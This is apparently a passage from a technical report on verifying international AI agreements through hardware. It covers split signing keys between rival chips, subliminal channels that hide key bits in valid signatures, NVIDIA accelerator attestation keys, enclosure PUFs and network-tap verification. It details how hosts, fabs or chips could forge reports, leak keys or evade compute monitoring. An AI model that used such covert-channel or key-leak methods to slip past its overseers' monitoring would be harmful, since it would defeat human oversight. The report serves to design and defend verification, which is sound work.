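Suppose the host and the rival each make a chip, and both sit side by side in the host's data centre. The table continues the toy example, in which public values are remainders after division by 23 and secret values are remainders after division by 11. The hash e of the report is 5.

| | Host's chip | Rival's chip | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the private key | 3 | 4 | 7, which neither chip holds |
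| Public share | 2³ = 8 | 2⁴ = 16 | 8 × 16 → 13 |
| Random number for this report | 2 | 6 | 8, which neither chip holds |
| Public form of the random number | 2² = 4 | 2⁶ → 18 | 4 × 18 → 3 |
| Answer, r − 5x | 9 | 8 | 9 + 8 → 6 |

A verifier computes 2⁶ × 13⁵, which leaves a remainder of 3 and so matches the combined random value.

The host may know everything about its own chip, including a recording of its PUF, but it lacks the rival's share. Each chip can store its share under its own PUF, which solves the storage problem as long as the rival's fab keeps its records secret. To forge a report, the host has to attack the rival's chip in a laboratory. The rival cannot forge a violation without the host's share, which never leaves the host's building. The host therefore cannot easily dismiss a true report as a forgery.

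However, either chip can prevent a signature. The host can program its chip to refuse to sign any report of a violation, and the rival can make its chip refuse to sign good reports to create suspicion. The other chips can check each answer separately against the sending chip's public share, so they can identify which chip sent a wrong answer. A missing answer is harder to interpret, because the host controls the cables and the power and can disconnect the rival's chip, then claim that the chip refused to sign.

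If a third chip came from a neutral country and any two of the three could sign, one refusal would not block a signature. However, the host could then forge reports with only its own share and the neutral one.

| Arrangement | Leaking chips it can withstand | Refusing chips it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0 | 0 |
| Two chips, both must sign | 1 | 0 |
| Three chips, all must sign | 2 | 0 |
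| Three chips, any two can sign | 1 | 1 |

For a treaty, it seems better to require both states' signatures and to agree that a missing report leads to an inspection. The states can see a refusal to sign and respond to it, but they may never detect a forged report.

If the chips only need to sign reports, the two states could avoid splitting a key. Each chip could sign with its own ordinary key, and the verifier could require both signatures. This gives the same protection against forgery, and the rival can still receive a warning from its own chip when the host's chip refuses to sign. Splitting a key is more useful for decryption, because a single chip with the whole key could read confidential data without the other chip.

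### Secrets hidden in valid signatures

The host also has reason to distrust the rival's chip, because it handles data about the host's machines and sends messages out of the building. The host can read every report before it leaves, but the signature looks like a random number, so a dishonest chip can hide information in it.

Gustavus Simmons discovered this in the 1970s and called it a subliminal channel. By his account, he was led to it by equipment for monitoring SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that the NSA thought his method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice. Simmons wrote his history 20 years later, partly from notes he no longer understood, and one reader of the site doubts the treaty background, though the channel itself is real.

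The leak uses the random number r that goes into each signature. The chip can try different values of r until the last eight bits of R, the part of the signature computed from r, match eight bits of the key. This takes 256 attempts on average, and 32 reports can carry a 256-bit key. Every signature is still valid, and if the chip encrypts the key first, the hidden bits look random. A signature scheme can remove the choice of r by computing it from the message and the private key, but nobody without the private key can check that the chip did so.

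Dauterman and colleagues close the channel by having a checker help choose r. The chip and the checker repeat the joint key-generation steps for every signature, so r is the sum of a number from each, and the checker gets only the public value R. The checker then confirms that the signature uses this R before letting the message out. Every signature in ECDSA, the scheme they used, has a second valid form, which leaves the chip one bit of choice, so the checker picks one of the two forms at random. Logging in took the device 57 milliseconds instead of 23.

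The choice of checker matters if the fab can predict the chip's random numbers. Anyone who knows the whole of r can compute the private key from a single signature. If the host's fab made the chip and the host also runs the checker, the host knows both parts of r, so the rival should contribute a part too. When two chips sign jointly, each contributes a part automatically. If they first exchange hashes of their random values, neither can control R and each protects its own share.

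A chip can still leak information by answering slightly early or late, which the host can prevent by releasing reports at fixed times. It could also contain a radio, so it needs shielding. It can also signal by refusing to sign. If the host discards a chip at its first refusal, the chip's only choice is when to refuse, if ever, which conveys log₂(T + 1) bits over T reports. For a chip that reports every hour for ten years, that is about 16 bits.

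Forgiving failures makes this leak much worse. If the states excuse ten missing reports over those ten years as ordinary faults, the pattern of gaps can convey about 142 bits, enough for a 128-bit seed from which someone could compute the key. A reliable PUF would therefore help the states limit this leak as well as avoid false alarms.

### What remains after each defence

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey such countermeasures in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and conclude that none is enough alone. They recommend several layers of checks, carried out by neutral organisations, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. Two rival states would probably do best with one chip from each, both required to sign, plus sampling and imaging to deter each fab from adding a back door. The table shows how well each defence works against the five cheats described earlier.

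| Defence | Simulated PUF | Biased cells | Pre-aged cells | Recorded PUF | Later leak | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading raw bits on sample chips | Only a poor fake | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | Good imitations and recordings |
| Imaging sample chips | Usually | If shapes change | No | No | Sometimes | Doping, lookalike gates and a dishonest layout |
| Adding an outside secret | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | A fab's ally who has the chip can decrypt the stored key |
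| Splitting the key between rival fabs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the key | Both fabs cheating, a laboratory attack on the honest chip, and refusal to sign |
| Co-signing | No | No | No | No | Only through signatures | Timing, refusals and radios |

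## Keys in AI chips and in proposals for verifying AI agreements

Two states that build a verification chip can choose its fab and how it gets its key, but they cannot do so for the AI accelerators (the chips that train and run large AI models) already in data centres. NVIDIA, the largest supplier, both installs and certifies the identity keys in its recent accelerators.

### How NVIDIA's accelerators get their keys

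The key supports confidential computing, which hides data from the owner of a machine while the machine works on it. A company that rents an accelerator in someone else's building wants proof that the chip is genuine and has its protections switched on before sending a valuable AI model to it. According to NVIDIA, the H100 was the first graphics processor to offer confidential computing.

Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that each H100 has its own private identity key in fuses. NVIDIA keeps the public half, and "all copies of these private keys are destroyed" during manufacture. This wording suggests key injection, because a chip that generated its own key and wrote it straight into its fuses would leave no copies to destroy. NVIDIA does not explain in these documents which machine generates the key, who runs that machine, or how a customer could confirm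 that the copies are gone.

The newer Blackwell chips seem to work the same way. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a private signing key "fused at the time of manufacturing" that is never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also refers to a key fused onto the chip. NVIDIA doesn't mention a PUF when describing these keys, but the chips could still use one.

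*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier checks an H100. At start-up the chip measures its firmware and some of its security fuses, and derives an attestation key from the results. It uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. An NVIDIA authority signs the certificate for the identity key, and two more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root, which is self-signed. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the chip's measurements with approved values from another NVIDIA service.

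A verifier who follows this procedure relies on NVIDIA for the root certificate, the revocation list and the approved values. Whoever controls the authority that signs identity certificates could also certify a key that no real chip holds.

For the switches that connect its accelerators, NVIDIA keeps the attestation key in a separate security chip and has a certifying authority at each manufacturing facility. On BlueField-3, a network processor, customers can install their own certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Two states might use that feature to add a certificate that both have signed. They would no longer need NVIDIA's list of genuine devices, but they would still have to trust that nobody had copied the keys.

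Much of the rest is not public. Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, pieced the design together from patents, talks and experiments, because only one part of the system, a driver, is open source. In NVIDIA's patents, one security processor has sole access to the identity key and also produces the attestation report. In an NVIDIA presentation, a different processor produces the report. Gu and colleagues point out that this discrepancy makes no difference to a user, who has to trust both processors anyway. It would matter to treaty inspectors, though, because they would need to know which circuits handle the key before they could check them.

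NVIDIA, like Intel with SGX, does not promise protection against an attacker with a good laboratory. Nertney lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, and the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package.

Outsiders can check more of an open design, and its documents can reveal problems that a closed design might hide. For example, CHIPS Alliance says that a chip with Caliptra, its open-source security block, can move to a "scrap" state from any other state without a password, and that it then erases the secrets in its fuses. This is sensible for retiring old hardware, but under a treaty, a host that could reach the chip's test pins might use it to destroy an inconvenient key.

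### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market. The United States had reversed a ban on exporting the chip weeks earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) traced the concern partly to an American proposal to put tracking functions in advanced chips sold abroad.

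NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors for remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also opposes any hardware control that can disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. It argues that such a control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would exploit, and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

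Its historical example is the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993. Clipper encrypted data strongly, but the government could get access through key escrow, an arrangement in which someone else keeps a copy of each key. Researchers later found serious flaws in the chip. The example also applies to injected identity keys, because a factory can create a secret escrow by keeping the file of keys it injects.

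A regulator who suspects a hidden kill switch has the same difficulty as a treaty verifier who suspects a copied identity key, although the two mechanisms are different and the Chinese complaint was not about identity keys. Neither can confirm a denial like NVIDIA's, which may well be true, by studying a closed design.

NVIDIA's objection applies only partly to treaty verification, because both states would know about the hardware and consent to it. The warning about a single point of failure still applies if the hardware can disable accelerators, but it is weaker against a device that only signs reports.

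### What verification proposals need from a key

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check an agreement on AI. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices that tap network traffic or measure things such as power consumption, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Built-in features could give the clearest view of what a chip has done. But Baker and colleagues see severe security problems with them, including untrusted suppliers, and chips that turn out to be insecure may need replacing.

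Baker and colleagues' research list for AI chips includes open-source, heavily vetted designs for confidential computing, tamper-proofing, and secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved start-up code. Leading chipmakers would then have to adopt these designs. How the key is created also matters, because someone who thinks the supplier has the key won't be convinced by even a flawless confidential-computing design. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both the on-chip devices and the separate ones until research has made substantial progress.

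Petrie and Aarne propose flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a system that combines an open-source "guarantee processor" with a secure enclosure around the hardware. The processor monitors an accelerator and checks that its use follows agreed rules. In one version of the system, the enclosure is a PUF.

### A key made from the walls of a box

An ordinary PUF measures transistors, which usually survive when someone grinds the chip open. An enclosure PUF measures the barrier that an intruder has to break. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a conductive mesh inside the enclosure wall. It would work roughly as follows:

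1. A workshop builds the mesh into the wall. Small variations in the material give each mesh different electrical properties.
2. After someone seals the enclosure, a circuit inside measures the mesh, derives a key from the result and publishes the public half.
3. At each power-up, the circuit measures the mesh again and rebuilds the key.
4. If someone cuts or drills the wall, the measurements change and the circuit gets a different key. It can then no longer sign valid reports or decrypt its stored data.

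The enclosure needs no battery, because the damage remains until the next measurement. A chip fab cannot measure the mesh, which doesn't exist yet when the chip is made, but whoever assembles and seals the box might record the secret. Two states could assemble and seal it together as part of a joint enrolment. However, the circuit that reads the mesh is on a chip, and a malicious fab could design that chip to leak the finished key.

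Error correction can let the key survive a small hole in the mesh. Suppose the mesh gives 1,000 bits, 5% of them are wrong in a normal reading, and the code can correct 100 errors. A hole that randomises 60 bits flips about 30 of them. With the usual errors in the other 940 bits, the total is about 77, which the code can correct. A hole would have to randomise more than about 111 bits to destroy the key reliably. If the mesh has only 1% errors and the code corrects 30, the threshold falls to about 41 bits. The designer therefore needs a mesh that changes very little with heat and age but a great deal when someone cuts it.

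Petrie and Aarne acknowledge other limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, and an attacker might break in and take what they want before the next measurement. Active sensors can react within milliseconds, but they need power at all times. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two approaches.

Another problem arises if the enclosure is meant to make an accelerator unusable once opened. Losing the key must then disable the accelerator, so the key has to unlock something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. But all accelerators of one model may use the same firmware. In that case, an attacker with one unencrypted copy could run every opened device, and one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. A leak would not affect a key that only signs reports, because the firmware doesn't reveal that key.

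An attacker can also try to probe the key while the circuit is using it. A PUF that can produce many different keys does not solve this, because the device needs the same key every time it decrypts its stored data. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the wires and registers so that reaching them requires destroying the mesh first. That might stop a needle or a laser, but an attack through the power supply does not require breaking the mesh.

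Accelerators are also hard to seal in an enclosure because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. An enclosure around the chip alone has to fit under the cooling plate, so it must be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger one has to let air or liquid through. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a metal foam that lets air through but blocks tools, or a sealed liquid loop that transfers heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

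Repairs are a problem too, because opening the box destroys the key. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year. A box with one accelerator then has a 95% chance of staying closed all year, but a box with 72, the number in one of NVIDIA's large racks, has about a 2.5% chance. The operator could include spare accelerators and leave the broken ones inside. This is easier when all the accelerators connect through central switches than when each one passes data to its neighbours, as in Google's designs.

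IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices with the highest US government rating for tamper resistance. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though an older IBM device has been broken. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### Three places for the key

The table compares a key inside the AI chip, one in a separate verification chip, and one derived from an enclosure.

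| | In the AI chip | In a small verification chip | In the enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose factory matters | The advanced fab that makes the accelerator, which for NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell is TSMC in Taiwan | Any fab the states choose, including one in each state | The workshop that makes and seals the box, and the fab behind the chip that reads it |
| Can states add it to existing machines? | No, unless the chip already has a suitable key | Yes, for example on a plug-in card or a replacement network card | Yes in principle, if the cooling still works |
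| What a stolen key allows | Another machine can pose as that accelerator, receive confidential data and report false work | Forged reports about the machines the chip watches | Forged reports, and the box no longer proves that it is intact |

A key in the accelerator is the hardest to change. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The advantage is that signals inside one piece of silicon are much harder to fake than signals on a cable.

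A separate chip can be small and simple, and it doesn't need the most advanced process, so more fabs can make it and inspectors can examine it more easily. Petrie and Aarne particularly like the network card, because data travelling between servers has to pass through it and several companies already make their own. They also suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result. However, the host may find it easier to disconnect a separate chip or feed it false data, and a chip given false data would sign a false report even if its key were still secret.

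In flexHEG, the guarantee processors encrypt the traffic between accelerators, and each sender shares one temporary key with all its approved receivers. An attacker who compromises one receiver can therefore read or forge messages from every sender that shares a key with it. Petrie and Aarne propose that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their permanent private keys, which would expose forgeries but would not keep the messages secret.

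An enclosure key is a special case because its absence reveals a break-in. An attacker who learns the key before opening the box can copy it to another circuit, cut through the mesh and keep sending valid reports. Inspectors would then have to find the damage by looking at the box.

A verification chip could hash its own PUF secret together with one from the enclosure, so that a fab that had recorded the chip's PUF would still lack half the input. Petrie and Aarne also want each party that monitors manufacture to publish its own table of device public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables.

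### PUFs from hardware already in the building

States short of time might hope to avoid making new chips by using the SRAM in a server's many small controllers as a PUF. The error rates given earlier show roughly how reliable this would be. The last column shows how often a 128-bit key would fail with fifteen cells per bit, if all cells were equally noisy.

| Existing hardware | Bit error rate | Key failures |
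|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller memory at 25 °C (Zeinzinger and colleagues) | About 4% | 1 in 240,000 restarts |
| The same boards, worst reading between 10 and 50 °C | 11.4% | 1 in 90 restarts |
| Microcontroller memory after two years (Wang and colleagues) | 2.97% | 1 in 2.4 million restarts |
| Microcontroller memory without its unstable cells, after five hours of use | 1.67% | Fewer than 1 in 100 million restarts |
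| Resistors on microcontroller pins (Porlapothula and colleagues) | 0% | None seen, but at most 61 bits of randomness |

Stronger error-correcting codes could reduce the failures caused by noise. The main obstacle is that any program running early enough during start-up can read the cells. The host owns these machines, and if a controller lacks secure boot, the host can load its own start-up code, record the pattern once and compute the key from then on. It could also have done this before the treaty existed.

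Secure boot would block such a program, but only NVIDIA can sign the firmware on its accelerators, so outsiders could not add a PUF there without the company's help. Nertney reports that the firmware clears the chip's registers and internal memory before handing the chip over, so the start-up values would be gone before a customer's software could read them. A software PUF is therefore more useful in equipment that the rival brings to the site, such as a sensor, than in a machine the host already owns.

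### Verification with little trust in chip secrets

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026 draft) advises researchers to put much less effort into chips that two rival states can both trust. It cites three decades of work on electronics for checking nuclear treaties, which produced only extremely simple chips that both sides trust. In the paper's scheme, neither state trusts a chip from outside its own industry, even after inspection. PUFs, seals and signing keys can add protection against counterfeits and tampering, but the scheme never relies on them alone.

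Cankaya's design puts network taps at the edge of a group of AI servers. Each tap is a simple device with no software that hashes everything passing along the cable. The rival receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the original data. Later the rival picks some hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room on the host's site. Each state has its own computers there, which rerun the AI work and check that it produces the same output. A result leaves the room only if both states' computers agree.

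Each state then has to prevent its rival's devices from secretly sending out other information. A glass splitter copies the light from each tap, so the host can calculate the hashes itself and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The host also retransmits the signal with its own equipment, which removes information hidden in the timing or colour of the light. Another splitter lets the rival's device check that the host passed the message on unchanged. Both states need to inspect only parts without digital logic, such as splitters and one-way links.

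A stolen key is much less useful here. If the host replaced a tap and forged its hashes, it would still need data that matched them and gave the right results when the rival's computer repeated the work. The host could still invent a record of innocent work and use the accelerators for something else, so Cankaya adds checks on whether the declared work accounts for the available computing power.

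Without a secret key, the design depends on guards, cameras and inspectors to watch the taps and cables continuously and control who enters the building. The host must also store a great deal of network traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly, which ordinary networking software cannot do. Cankaya aims to keep the total cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but has so far offered the design mainly as a draft for experts to criticise.

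Even this design may need keys, because the host could drop some of the hashes on their way from the tap to the rival. Cankaya suggests that the taps might sign running summaries of their hashes, so that the rival would notice if any were missing. Each tap would then hold a private key inside the host's building. That key would be easier to protect than most, because the rival could make the tap in its own fab and guards would already be watching the tap.
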